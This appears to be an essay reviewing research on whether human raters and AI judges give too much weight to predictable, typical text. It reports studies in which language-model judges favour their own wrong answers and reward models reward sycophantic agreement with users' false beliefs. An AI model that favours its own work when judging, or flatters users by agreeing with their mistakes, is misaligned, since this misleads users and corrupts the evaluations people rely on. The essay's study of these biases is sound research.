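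### Does quality rise with a text's probability?

Researchers who generated text with language models long assumed that more probable text would be better. Machine translation systems search for the most probable translation, and widening the search improves quality up to a point, then lowers it. A translation model's most probable output is often an empty string.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020; a different team from the one behind *Verbalized Sampling*) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". They chose the passages to cover a wide range of probabilities under the language model. Ratings rose with probability up to a total log-probability of −58.09, then fell. That peak is at about 1.9 nats of surprise per token if these passages had 30 tokens, like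 those in the team's main experiment.

The researchers called the fall at the high end the "likelihood trap." In one of their examples, the prompt describes the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 football season. A reasonable continuation, with a log-probability of −74, discusses the players. A far more probable one, at −14, says the team is in the thick of the race and then repeats the prompt almost word for word. Continuations with very low probability are gibberish.

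The failures at both ends are much cruder than the difference between a stock joke and a fresh one. The trap contains repetition and nonsense, so it doesn't show that people dislike competent but bland writing. Passages more probable than those at the ratings peak made up less than 0.5% of what the model would produce by ordinary sampling, so across almost all of its normal output, more probable text got higher ratings.

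Because people gave those ratings, a bias toward familiar text could account for part of the curve's rise. The curve does show that people like probable text only up to a point, and that they are plainly right to prefer it to the gibberish at the low end. Finding out how much of the rise reflects better writing would require judging the same passages by an outside standard or deliberately changing their predictability, as researchers attempted in 2026.

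Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues also built a generator that favours probable passages but discards any above the curve's peak, the point past which quality falls as probability rises. It avoided the trap of highly probable but poor passages, but still performed worse than standard methods. Probability may track quality across a varied set of passages without being a good target for a generator.

### Text with the expected amount of information

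Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an explanation for the peak. In information theory, the less probable a text is, the more information it carries, measured as $I(y) = -\log q(y)$, where $q$ is the language model's probability for text $y$. Too much information makes a text hard to process, and too little makes it dull. They therefore suggested that text seems natural when its information content is close to the average for human language. That average is the entropy, $H$, so good text should lie in the interval

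$$H - \varepsilon \;\le\; I(y) \;\le\; H + \varepsilon$$

for some small margin $\varepsilon$. The answer that raters like best would then be about as predictable as ordinary writing, not as predictable as possible.

To test this, the researchers generated short stories and news summaries by several methods and had five people judge each text. They estimated the entropy for each prompt or article by sampling 100 texts from the model. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy got higher ratings on average than texts outside that range. The human-written originals also clustered around the entropy, and judges ranked them first or tied for first 63% of the time. The lowest-ranked texts tended to carry too little information. The same pattern held per token, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

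That last result partly reflects which texts were compared. Several of the methods search for high-probability text, so many passages in the sample were too predictable. If the sample had been full of garbled answers, the worst texts would probably have carried too much information instead. Meister and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, and their ratings are again human judgements of quality, fluency and similar properties. Their work does give a reason to expect a peak and a rough idea of where to look for it.

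### What happens in tuned models

Both studies used models that developers had not tuned on human preferences. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied a tuned version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They sampled about 50,000 answers to 1,000 prompts, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). They compared each answer's log-probability under the untuned model with its score from a reward model.

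Among individual answers, more probable text tended to get a higher reward (rank correlation 0.38). But when whole collections of answers were compared, those with higher average probability tended to have lower average reward (correlation −0.93). Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

The negative correlation follows largely from how tuning works. In the ideal case, a tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to the untuned probability $p(y)$ multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly tuning follows it. Taking logarithms gives

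$$\log q_{\text{tuned}}(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

In a very large sample from the tuned model, the average of the left side settles near a fixed value, so if the average $\log p(y)$ goes up, the average reward has to go down. This holds regardless of what raters prefer, so the −0.93 is not evidence that people find conventional answers worse.

The 0.38 is closer to what a rater faces, but quality was measured by a reward model's score, which may share any bias the raters had. Tan and colleagues also used total log-probability, so differences in length affect the result. The 0.38 could mean either that probable answers are better or that reward models overvalue them, and the experiment doesn't show which. Correctness would be a better test, and *When are likely answers right?* found that the link between probability and correctness depends on the task.

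### The same preference on either side of a peak

If quality does have a peak, no single weight on typicality can be right for every pair of answers. Let $s$ be an answer's average surprise per token, so that a lower $s$ means a more typical answer, and let $h$ be the level at which quality is highest. As a simple illustration, suppose quality falls off with the square of the distance from $h$:

$$\text{quality}(s) = -(s - h)^2$$

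For a more typical answer A and a less typical answer B, the difference in quality is

$$\text{quality}(s_A) - \text{quality}(s_B) = (s_B - s_A)\,(s_A + s_B - 2h)$$

The first factor is positive because A is more typical, so A is better exactly when the average surprise of the two answers is above $h$.

When $h = 2.0$, the more typical answer can be better in one pair and worse in another, even if both pairs have the same gap of 0.6 nats. If the answers are at 2.2 and 2.8, perhaps a plain explanation and a muddled one, the more typical answer is better by $0.6 \times 1.0 = 0.60$. If they are at 1.4 and 2.0, perhaps a string of clichés and ordinary good prose, the more typical answer is worse by $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. A rater who always favours the more typical answer therefore chooses well in the first pair and badly in the second.

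This may be why labelers in the 2020 summarisation study stopped favouring the more probable summary once both summaries came from tuned models. Tuning may have moved the summaries close to the level of typicality at which quality peaks, where small changes in typicality make little difference to quality. The study can't confirm this, because a narrower range of typicality would also have weakened the association between probability and preference.

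A peak also makes it harder to compare the weight raters give typicality with the weight that is justified. If the differences in quality are treated as log-odds, the justified weight is 1.0 per nat for the muddled pair and −0.6 for the clichéd one. An analyst who fits a single weight to equal numbers of both kinds of pair gets about 0.2. Raters who applied a weight of 0.2 to every pair would then appear unbiased, even though they gave typicality too little weight in the muddled pairs and too much in the clichéd ones.

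## What tests can separate bias from sound judgement?

To test whether raters give typicality too much weight, researchers need more than records of raters' choices. They can compare the choices with a known answer, or change the text, the rater's experience or the conditions of judging. Much of the work so far uses language models as judges. This can reveal flaws in the methods, but a model's preferences aren't evidence of what people prefer.

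### Checking choices against a known answer

Researchers can use tasks with checkable answers to see what raters do when the typical answer is wrong. Raters with sound judgement will mostly reject it if they can spot the error, while biased raters will keep choosing it more often than the accuracy of typical answers justifies.

Language models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers, and the closest precedent is research on whether they do so out of bias or because those answers are better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, call it a bias when a model scores its own text higher than other text that people consider equally good.

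Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, judged answer quality by correctness instead of human opinion. They gave 11 models mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Each model then judged its own answers against those of seven other models and saw every pair in both orders. To separate legitimate from harmful self-preference, the researchers used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

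In the strongest models, most self-preference was legitimate. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% of the time on the factual questions.

The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because the model was seldom the one in the wrong. Let $p$ be the share of these pairs in which its own answer was correct, and suppose it always chose that answer when it was. The legitimate share of its self-preference would be

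$$\frac{p}{p + 0.86\,(1-p)}$$

This equals 0.966 when $p$ is about 0.96. A judge that always picked its own answer without reading either one would therefore have a legitimate share of about 96%. The calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over seven opponents, but it shows that a high legitimate share is weak evidence of good judging.

If the typical answer is the correct one in 90% of pairs where only one answer is correct, a rater who always picks it will be right 90% of the time without judging correctness at all. The other 10% of pairs, where the typical answer is wrong, show whether she can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

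When a model judges answers to a question it got wrong, it might choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one. Even an 86% rate of choosing the wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model favours its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours its own work should vote for its own wrong answer more often than for the substitute.

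They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods measured exceeded the control, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The 10.4% is an average, and judges differed widely, as these examples show. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

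| Judge and task | Chance of voting for its own inferior answer | Chance of voting for another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62% | 43% | +19 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 33% | 38% | −5 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 points |

The 54% for Qwen2.5-72B is lower than the 86% in the original study partly because Roytburg and colleagues average the probability that the judge gives to each answer, while Chen and colleagues count final verdicts. The mathematics result rests on only 20 problems that the model got wrong, but there is a similar excess on 50 factual questions that it got wrong.

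GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models. The summaries had no answer key, so the researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to identify the inferior ones. The control is also imperfect because one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. The conclusions held when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, but the estimates were less precise.

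Research on raters needs the same control, an unusual wrong answer. Suppose raters choose a common but wrong explanation of a symptom over the right one 40% of the time. If they also choose an unusual wrong explanation over the same right one 35% of the time, most of their mistakes come from the difficulty of the question. Typicality accounts for at most five percentage points, and removing a bias toward typical answers wouldn't correct the other 35.

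### Making a text less predictable without making it worse

Jokes and stories have no correct answer, so researchers could instead show people two texts of equal quality that differ in predictability and see which one they choose. Unbiased raters should split evenly, so a preference for the predictable text would suggest bias. Experiments have already tested padding and jargon in a similar way by rewriting texts, but predictability is harder to change without changing something else.

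Nik Khah and Bahreini used short stories to test whether training on human preferences makes a model favour predictable writing. In their main experiment, each version of two small language models, from the base model to the fully tuned one, judged the same 200 pairs of stories. If the training had this effect, later versions should have favoured the predictable story more. When asked which story was better, no trained version favoured the predictable one by even one percentage point more than the base model did, on the best estimate. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so a rise of about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most.

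These judges were models, so we can't conclude from the result whether human raters like predictable writing. The comparison also had a flaw that human studies could share. The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, and writing from later stages is more predictable. A judge might seem indifferent to predictability because it marks stories down for predictable prose but marks them up for some other quality of later-stage writing. When the researchers controlled for training stage on the longer stories, some estimates changed sign.

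They then tried to build cleaner pairs, in which one model wrote both stories and only predictability differed. They tried three methods:

- **Asking.** They told the model to write a response that it would give a probability of less than 10%. The stories came out slightly more predictable, if anything. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that the model turned to melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which a base model may well expect.
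- **Heating.** They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3. This made the stories much less predictable.
- **Selecting.** They wrote nothing new and paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Choosing pairs for a wide gap exaggerates the gap, so they chose on one half of each story's tokens and measured on the other half.

Nik Khah and Bahreini then read four pairs from each of the last two methods without knowing which story was which. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on how coherent, complete and true to the prompt it was. They had decided beforehand that every less predictable story had to score at least 3 and the median had to be at least 4.

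| Method | Average increase in surprise (nats per token) | Scores of stories meant to be less predictable | Scores of their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | −0.03 | not scored | not scored |
| Heating | 0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Selecting | 0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Both methods that lowered predictability failed the rule because some of the stories didn't make sense. In one heated story, a map shows a river, the next line says the river hasn't existed for centuries, and someone then asks why the map doesn't show it. In one selected story, an inherited debt turns into a thriving business. In another, a clock is a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next.

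The two raters judged the more predictable story better in six of the eight pairs. They may be biased toward predictable writing, but a sensible reader would also reject a story that contradicts itself. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the more predictable ones.

One pair is more suggestive of bias. If the scores are listed in the same order as the pairs, the raters preferred the more predictable story in that pair even though it scored 3 for coherence and the other story scored 4. But readers can reasonably prefer a story for reasons other than coherence, and a single pair is very weak evidence.

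Nik Khah and Bahreini report these counts without a statistical test. The raters agreed on one joint score per story, so the data contain only one set of opinions. They had also picked four of the eight pairs because the gap in predictability was especially wide. Even if the pairs had been a random sample, coin tosses would favour the predictable story in six or more of eight pairs about 14% of the time.

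Stories selected from the ordinary set may also differ too little in predictability to study. If Zhang and colleagues' estimate from HelpSteer applied here, the gap of 0.18 nats would raise the more predictable story's chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5%. Detecting that reliably would take more than 3,000 independent comparisons. The heated stories have a gap large enough to study, at 0.77 nats, but more of it may come with damage to the story.

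Better pairs may be possible, because the surprising words in the three broken stories weren't concentrated in the sentences that broke the logic. A human editor might be able to fix the contradictions and keep most of the unusual wording. Readers other than the experiment's raters would then have to confirm that the repaired stories were as good as the predictable ones.

### Changing what the rater has seen before

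Researchers can avoid damaging the texts by changing how familiar they are to raters instead of editing them. Suppose two answers give different explanations for dizziness. A few days before comparing the answers, half the raters proofread a page containing the first explanation, and the other half proofread a page containing the second. Researchers assign the pages at random, so the two groups should differ only in what they have recently seen.

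In one test, raters are randomly assigned to proofread one of two explanations and then choose the better one. If raters judge only quality, both groups should choose the first explanation equally often. If familiarity itself sways them, each group should choose the explanation it proofread more often than the other group does. That difference would be a bias within the experiment, because random assignment carries no information about which explanation is better.

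The earlier page must not give raters a reason to believe the explanation. If the page came from a medical textbook, raters would be right to take it as evidence. Spelling exercises or pages with the sources removed would be safer.

Studies of whether repetition makes statements seem truer have used much the same method. In those studies, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If it raised the perceived quality of an answer by as much, and opinions of the two answers varied independently, raters would choose the repeated answer about 60% of the time. An experiment would then need about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If raters chose the repeated answer 53% of the time, it would need about 2,200.

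Those studies asked people whether statements were true, not which of two chatbot answers they preferred. A rater comparing full answers has more information to judge by than someone reading a single line of trivia, so the effect could be much smaller. Ordinary preference datasets can't show whether it is, because they record which answer won but not what the rater had read beforehand.

Experiments on models offer a loose analogy, because researchers can alter a model and give it the same texts again. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own news summaries, and both became more than 90% accurate. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. But the training also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could have strengthened both recognition and preference. The researchers say the correlation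 doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

They also labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. The labels had no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2. Researchers could similarly tell raters that an answer is "the standard explanation", but this would be a weaker test than prior exposure, because a rater who believes the label has learned that experts agree with the answer and ought to give that some weight.

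Familiarity also varies naturally. In the same study, two models sometimes each preferred their own summary to the other's. They couldn't both be right about which was better, so this revealed a bias without an independent measure of quality. Raters who learned from different textbooks could provide a similar test if each group favours the explanation from its own book. This works only when the same standard applies to both groups, as with correctness. If raters are judging what suits the reader, each group may be right about its own readers.

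An exposure experiment can show that familiarity affects choices, but not how much of the preference in real training data is unjustified. Reber and Unkelbach would say that trusting easy text is a good habit that the experimenter has exploited. To answer them, researchers would have to measure how often familiar answers are right in the data raters actually see.

### Giving raters time, references or a criterion

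If raters favour conventional answers because they are hurried, better working conditions should reduce the preference. But extra time and reference books have different effects, and the three reasons for preferring a conventional answer lead to different predictions.

| Why the rater prefers the conventional answer | Effect of more time alone | Effect of reference books |
|---|---|---|
| She mistakes easy reading for quality | preference shrinks | preference shrinks |
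| She uses familiarity as a cue to facts she can't check | little change | preference shrinks |
| The user wants a conventional answer | little change | little change |

A rater who can consult a medical encyclopedia no longer needs familiarity as a cue, so her preference for conventional answers would shrink even if relying on familiarity had been sensible. A more telling test compares raters who have extra time with raters who don't, when neither group can look anything up. If extra time alone reduces the preference, some of that preference probably came from hasty impressions.

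That comparison isn't perfect either. With more time, a rater may work out a fact for herself, such as whether the arithmetic is right. A bias could also persist in raters who are trying hard to avoid it, since an illusion can survive careful thought and last-minute general warnings had no detectable effect in the repetition studies.

The effect of giving raters a stated criterion is harder to interpret. If an employer asks raters to choose "the more accurate answer", they may stop favouring cover letters that look like cover letters. Their preference for convention would shrink, but only because the instruction replaced the user's standard with a different one. An experiment should therefore state more explicitly the criterion raters were already supposed to apply.

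Asking for written reasons has a similar limit. A rater who says one answer is clearer may be giving her real reason or justifying a choice she had already made. Reasons are more useful if she has to give them before picking a winner, for example by listing each answer's errors.

The evidence from models is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that model judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and less often still when they reasoned at length. But the long reasoning came from different versions of the models, specially trained for it, so the training could explain some of the improvement.

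Roytburg and colleagues retested step-by-step reasoning with their control for hard questions and found that the benefit was inconsistent. Qwen models seemed to favour their own answers more when they reasoned first, and self-preference rose similarly across the factual questions as a whole. Reasoning may have helped the judges find correct answers without making them any fairer to other models.

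The wording of the criterion can also matter more than researchers expect. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked their model judges by pairing each story with a copy whose words were in random order. One of the Zephyr models chose the real story 88% of the time when asked which text was "better", but chose the scrambled words 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative". People are unlikely to make that mistake, but they might also take "creative" to mean "unusual". A human study should include some pairs with an obvious winner to check that raters have understood the question.

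### Pairing a typical wrong answer with an unusual right one

In most pairs, the more typical answer is also the more correct one, or the two qualities conflict only slightly. Researchers can learn more from each choice by pairing a typical answer that contains an error with an unusual one that is correct. A rater who can spot the error and cares about it should pick the unusual answer, but a strong enough preference for typical answers would lead her to pick the wrong one.

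Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, paired computer-generated images so that one matches the prompt and the other is more typical but wrong. One prompt is for an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a much more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. Other pairs contrast a penguin with a robin or a bean bag with a chair. In a third group, which shows people, the "typical" image follows a social stereotype.

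The image experiment did not have the problem that spoiled the story experiment. The correct and incorrect images had almost identical average scores on two automatic measures of visual quality, so general polish is unlikely to explain the choices. The researchers also checked that each image matched its own detailed description before using it.

Six people judged 900 pairs, and 10 automatic methods scored the same images. The table shows how often the majority of people, and four of the methods, favoured the correct image.

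| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a text | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore, trained on people's choices between images | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward, trained on people's ratings and rankings of images | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5, asked to judge only correctness | 56% | 51% | 54% |

People chose the correct image in 82% to 91% of responses. The rest were either votes for the typical image or answers that neither was better. This is the most direct evidence here that people can put correctness ahead of typicality when the two conflict.

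The study is weaker evidence of how ordinary raters behave. Participants were told not to prefer an image because it was common, realistic, attractive or prototypical. Every participant got this instruction, so we can't tell how much it helped. The errors were also easy to check by looking. A rater can quickly count branches, but can't tell by looking whether an explanation of dizziness is right.

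A method that ignored the errors and did not favor typical images would get about half of the pairs right. CLIPScore and PickScore did much worse than that, so something made them favor the typical image. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it scored each image separately on a four-point scale, and the study counts equal scores as failures, so some of its failures may be ties.

PickScore was trained on human choices but did far worse than the people in this study. This fits the earlier finding that reward models can exaggerate a preference or acquire one that people don't have. But the people who supplied PickScore's training data had different instructions and may have favoured typical images themselves. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

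Roy and colleagues also trained their own scoring model on such pairs. It chose the correct image 91% to 98% of the time, more often than the human majority did, but its agreement with people on individual pairs was low. In every training pair, the less typical image was the correct one, so a model could do well by learning to prefer less typical images, such as a cockroach over a cat, without counting the branches. Human participants could use the same shortcut if they noticed the pattern, so an experiment should also include pairs in which the typical image is correct.

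Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define a similar bias for text. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and pair an answer that agrees with an answer that corrects the user. Their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

$$B = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}$$

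The belief is false in every prompt, so a positive $B$ means that raters lean toward agreement even though it is wrong. Typicality alone doesn't show whether an answer is good, since a typical answer may be right or wrong.

The average log-odds can favour correcting the user even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where its error is glaring. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the average reward would be slightly higher for correcting the user.

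Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The study didn't measure $B$ in people.

They also suggest that a rater might favour agreement because she likes the more supportive answer or because she shares the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and they conjecture that this produces more sycophantic models. Popular misconceptions pose the same problem for typicality. A rater who believes a myth will choose the typical wrong answer because she thinks it is true, even if she doesn't care how familiar it sounds.

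Even a rater with no opinion of her own could reasonably lean toward the wrong answer in these experiments. If users' beliefs are usually right and she can't check the facts, an answer's agreement with the user is valid evidence that it is correct. Likewise, if typical answers are usually right, sensible raters will look biased on a test set made up entirely of typical answers that are wrong.

### The most decisive design

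The strongest test would include both pairs in which the typical answer is right and pairs in which it is wrong, and record how often each kind occurs in real training data. Researchers can use a rater's choices on both kinds to work out how often she would have to think typical answers are right for those choices to make sense.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to notice a difference from her tendency to favour one response, provides the calculation. Let $H$ be how often she picks the typical answer when it is right, and $F$ how often she picks it when it is wrong. In the standard version of the theory, where her impressions follow two bell curves of equal width and both kinds of mistake matter equally, she acts as if typical answers are right with probability $\pi$, where

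$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{z(H)^2 - z(F)^2}{2}$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(95\%)$ is 1.64. If $\pi$ is higher than the true share, the rater gives typicality too much weight. The table shows three imaginary raters judging data in which the typical answer is right in 70% of the pairs where only one answer is right.

| Rater | Picks the typical answer when it is right | Picks the typical answer when it is wrong | Acts as if typical answers are right | Weight on typicality |
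|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 90% | 10% | 50% of the time | too low |
| Tom | 95% | 40% | 79% of the time | too high |
| Ines | 80% | 60% | 58% of the time | too low |

Tom is the biased rater, even though he makes fewer mistakes than Ines. Ines chooses the typical wrong answer most often, but she should rely on typicality more than she does, because she can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Under her best policy, she would choose the typical answer in about 87% of the pairs where it is wrong. She would make more mistakes on those pairs and fewer on the others, and her overall accuracy would rise from 68% to 71%.

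To estimate the true share, researchers would need a random sample of pairs from the kind of data developers use, including pairs in which neither the raters nor the researchers expected a conflict. They would also need a method of checking correctness that doesn't depend on how familiar an answer sounds. Running code or checking a mathematical proof would work well. Medical experts would have to work from references, without seeing the raters' choices, because an expert's quick judgement might have the same bias.

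Raters should work under their usual conditions and get no feedback during the test, since feedback could teach them a new rule. Because misconceptions can also produce Tom's pattern, some pairs should offer the same right answer alongside an unusual wrong one. Exposing raters at random to the unusual answer a few days earlier would then show whether familiarity itself changes their choice.

Precise estimates would require many judgements. With 1,000 independent judgements of each kind, Tom's 79% would have a 95% interval of about 75% to 82%, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from 70%. No single rater is likely to judge that many checked pairs, so researchers would have to combine raters while allowing for differences in their skill. If an expert took 15 minutes to check each pair, 2,000 pairs would take 500 hours.

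## Does the verdict depend on the task and on who is judging?

A test of raters could easily give one result when they compare arithmetic answers and another when they compare poems. The properties of a task that matter most are how many good answers it has and how easily a rater can check them.

Tasks differ in how many good answers they have and in how easily a rater can check them. "What is 17 times 24?" has one right answer, which a rater can confirm with a calculator. The question about dizziness also has a right answer for the person asking, but a rater needs medical training to confirm it. A request to name a US state has fifty right answers, all easy to check. A request for a joke has any number of good answers, and the only way to check one is to see whether people laugh.

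The request for a state is unusually simple to judge because California and Delaware are equally correct. If raters favoured California, its correctness couldn't justify their preference. Most requests are less clear-cut. For example, many versions of a cover letter would be acceptable, but the expected form narrows the choice.

### When one answer is right

Raters who can check an answer can reject a typical one that is wrong, as most people did in the cockroach and cat experiment. They will still often choose typical answers, because on easy questions those are usually right.

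When several answers are right, a rater has to choose on other grounds. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined which answers people accept on a question-and-answer site for mathematics. The study measured how often a score ranks an accepted answer above one that wasn't accepted, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Automatic checks of formulas and proofs did so 55% of the time at best. Written criteria, such as whether the argument is brief and clear, did so 65% to 66% of the time.

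Perhaps most answers on the site are correct, so raters choose between them on clarity. But a program can't easily verify a proof written in ordinary prose, so the figure may be low only because the checks were crude.

A question can also have a definite answer that the judge has no practical way to confirm. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave language models long pieces of reasoning and asked whether the final answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged correctly 40% of the time unaided, 41% with only a list of criteria, and 80% with a reference answer. The newer GPT-5.2 went from 71% unaided to 82% with a reference answer. These judges were models, but a human rater told to "check for accuracy" and given nothing to check against is in much the same position.

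### What clinicians choose

A rater who can't check an answer may assume it is right because it reads like a textbook. Clinicians are the people best able to check medical answers, so their choices show how much style matters even to experts.

*Preferred, Not Safer* collected clinicians' choices on 9,236 prompts from 76 specialties, including both short questions and full case descriptions. For 5,168 comparisons, the study could check a clinician's choice against the safety scores the same clinician gave both answers.

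Clinicians rarely went against their own scores. They chose the answer they had rated less accurate in 2.1% of comparisons and the one they had rated more harmful in 4.0%. Ties, which give no reason to prefer either answer, were much more common, at about 37% of comparisons for accuracy and 42% for harmlessness. As in HelpSteer, answers with tied scores may still differ in accuracy or harmlessness.

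The researchers then tried to predict the choices from different sets of features. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect.

| Features used to predict the clinician's choice | Fit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Signs of refusing or referring the patient onward | 0.0002 |
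| All of these | 0.731 |

The paper's conclusion that "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) outweigh safety is too strong, because completeness and clarity also affect safety. A complete medical answer mentions the warning signs, and a patient may be harmed by misreading an unclear one. The two main sets of features also overlap a good deal, since together they predict the choice only somewhat better than either alone. And because one clinician supplied both the choice and the scores, a halo effect could have strengthened the link between them.

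The paper also compares whole models and describes a negative association between how much clinicians prefer a model and how safe its answers are. The evidence for this is weak. One figure gives a correlation of −0.61, but the preference scores and harmlessness failure rates listed for 12 models give about −0.06, which is almost zero. The models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate among shorter answers (a rank correlation of 0.62), but not among longer ones, where the correlation was 0.01.

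The models also faced different cases. Some had to read heart tracings, where 87% of accuracy ratings were failures, while others handled only text. A model's popularity with clinicians seems to be a poor indicator of its safety. OpenAI's GPT-OSS ranked first in preference but failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second and failed in 7.2%.

None of this measures typicality. The answers clinicians preferred were longer, but a long answer can be conventional or strange. Someone could use a base model to score the same answers for typicality, then add those scores to the regression alongside the clinicians' accuracy scores. That would be a better test than HelpSteer allowed, because the people judging accuracy know medicine. It would still be imperfect, because even experts find correctness hard to judge. The clinicians agreed with one another less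 about accuracy than about whether an answer was fair or confident.

### When many answers are good

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines which creative writing people prefer once texts with errors are removed. For its collection, WritingPreferenceBench, twenty language models wrote texts in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

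Eleven evaluators from a professional annotation service, each with eight hours of training, then scored the texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and fit to publish, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. A pair entered the collection if at least two of three evaluators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by a point or more. This produced 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

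The pairs are only loosely matched for length, although the researchers describe them as matched. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. A few very long texts account for much of the gap, since the medians were 962 and 792.

Four standard reward models picked the evaluators' preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than chance. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for a reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring, but that is the best result, from one model in one language. The three reasoning models averaged about 65% over both languages, and the weakest scored 50.3% on the Chinese pairs. Reasoning before scoring may well help, but by less than the gap between 52.7% and 81.8%.

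Although the average was near 50%, not every model was guessing. With 1,200 pairs, a model that guessed would usually land within three points of 50%. One standard reward model agreed with the evaluators on 62.6% of the English pairs, while another agreed on 46.8%. On fiction, the second model agreed on only 33.9%, so it usually gave the higher score to the story that evaluators found less creative.

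That suggests the reward model gives higher scores to formulaic writing. But the published results give two different models identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, so at least one set of scores is probably a copying error.

The study is even weaker evidence about human raters' taste. Its scoring guide told evaluators to mark predictable texts down, so their scores don't show whether they would have liked those texts without that instruction. Nobody measured typicality with a base model either. If reward models do badly here, the reason could be that the people who supplied their training data liked formulaic writing, that the data contained little fiction, or that ordinary raters want something other than what the guide rewards.

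Later models haven't done much better at the task. On a sample from the same collection, Chen, Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agreed with the evaluators 53% of the time, or 57% when given a list of criteria. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached 64% when it reasoned first.

Model judges don't always favour generic prose, though. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, score five passages by well-known authors and then altered versions of them. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by an average of 0.41 points out of ten. Replacing the author's voice with a generic one lowered it by 2.3 points, and by 5.7 for Virginia Woolf.

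The model sometimes recognised the passages, which may have raised the originals' scores, so part of that penalty could be for no longer sounding like Woolf. Fame also complicates the measure of typicality, because a base model that has seen Woolf's opening lines many times may predict them easily even though her style is unusual.

### Readers with and without literary training

Researchers disagree about whether people prefer AI writing to human writing, and the answer seems to depend largely on who is judging. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares several of the conflicting results. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, ordinary readers preferred AI poems to poems by canonical authors, including Shakespeare. In two other 2024 studies, literary experts preferred the work of professional writers to AI writing. The studies used different texts, however, so the difference in results may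 not be due to the readers.

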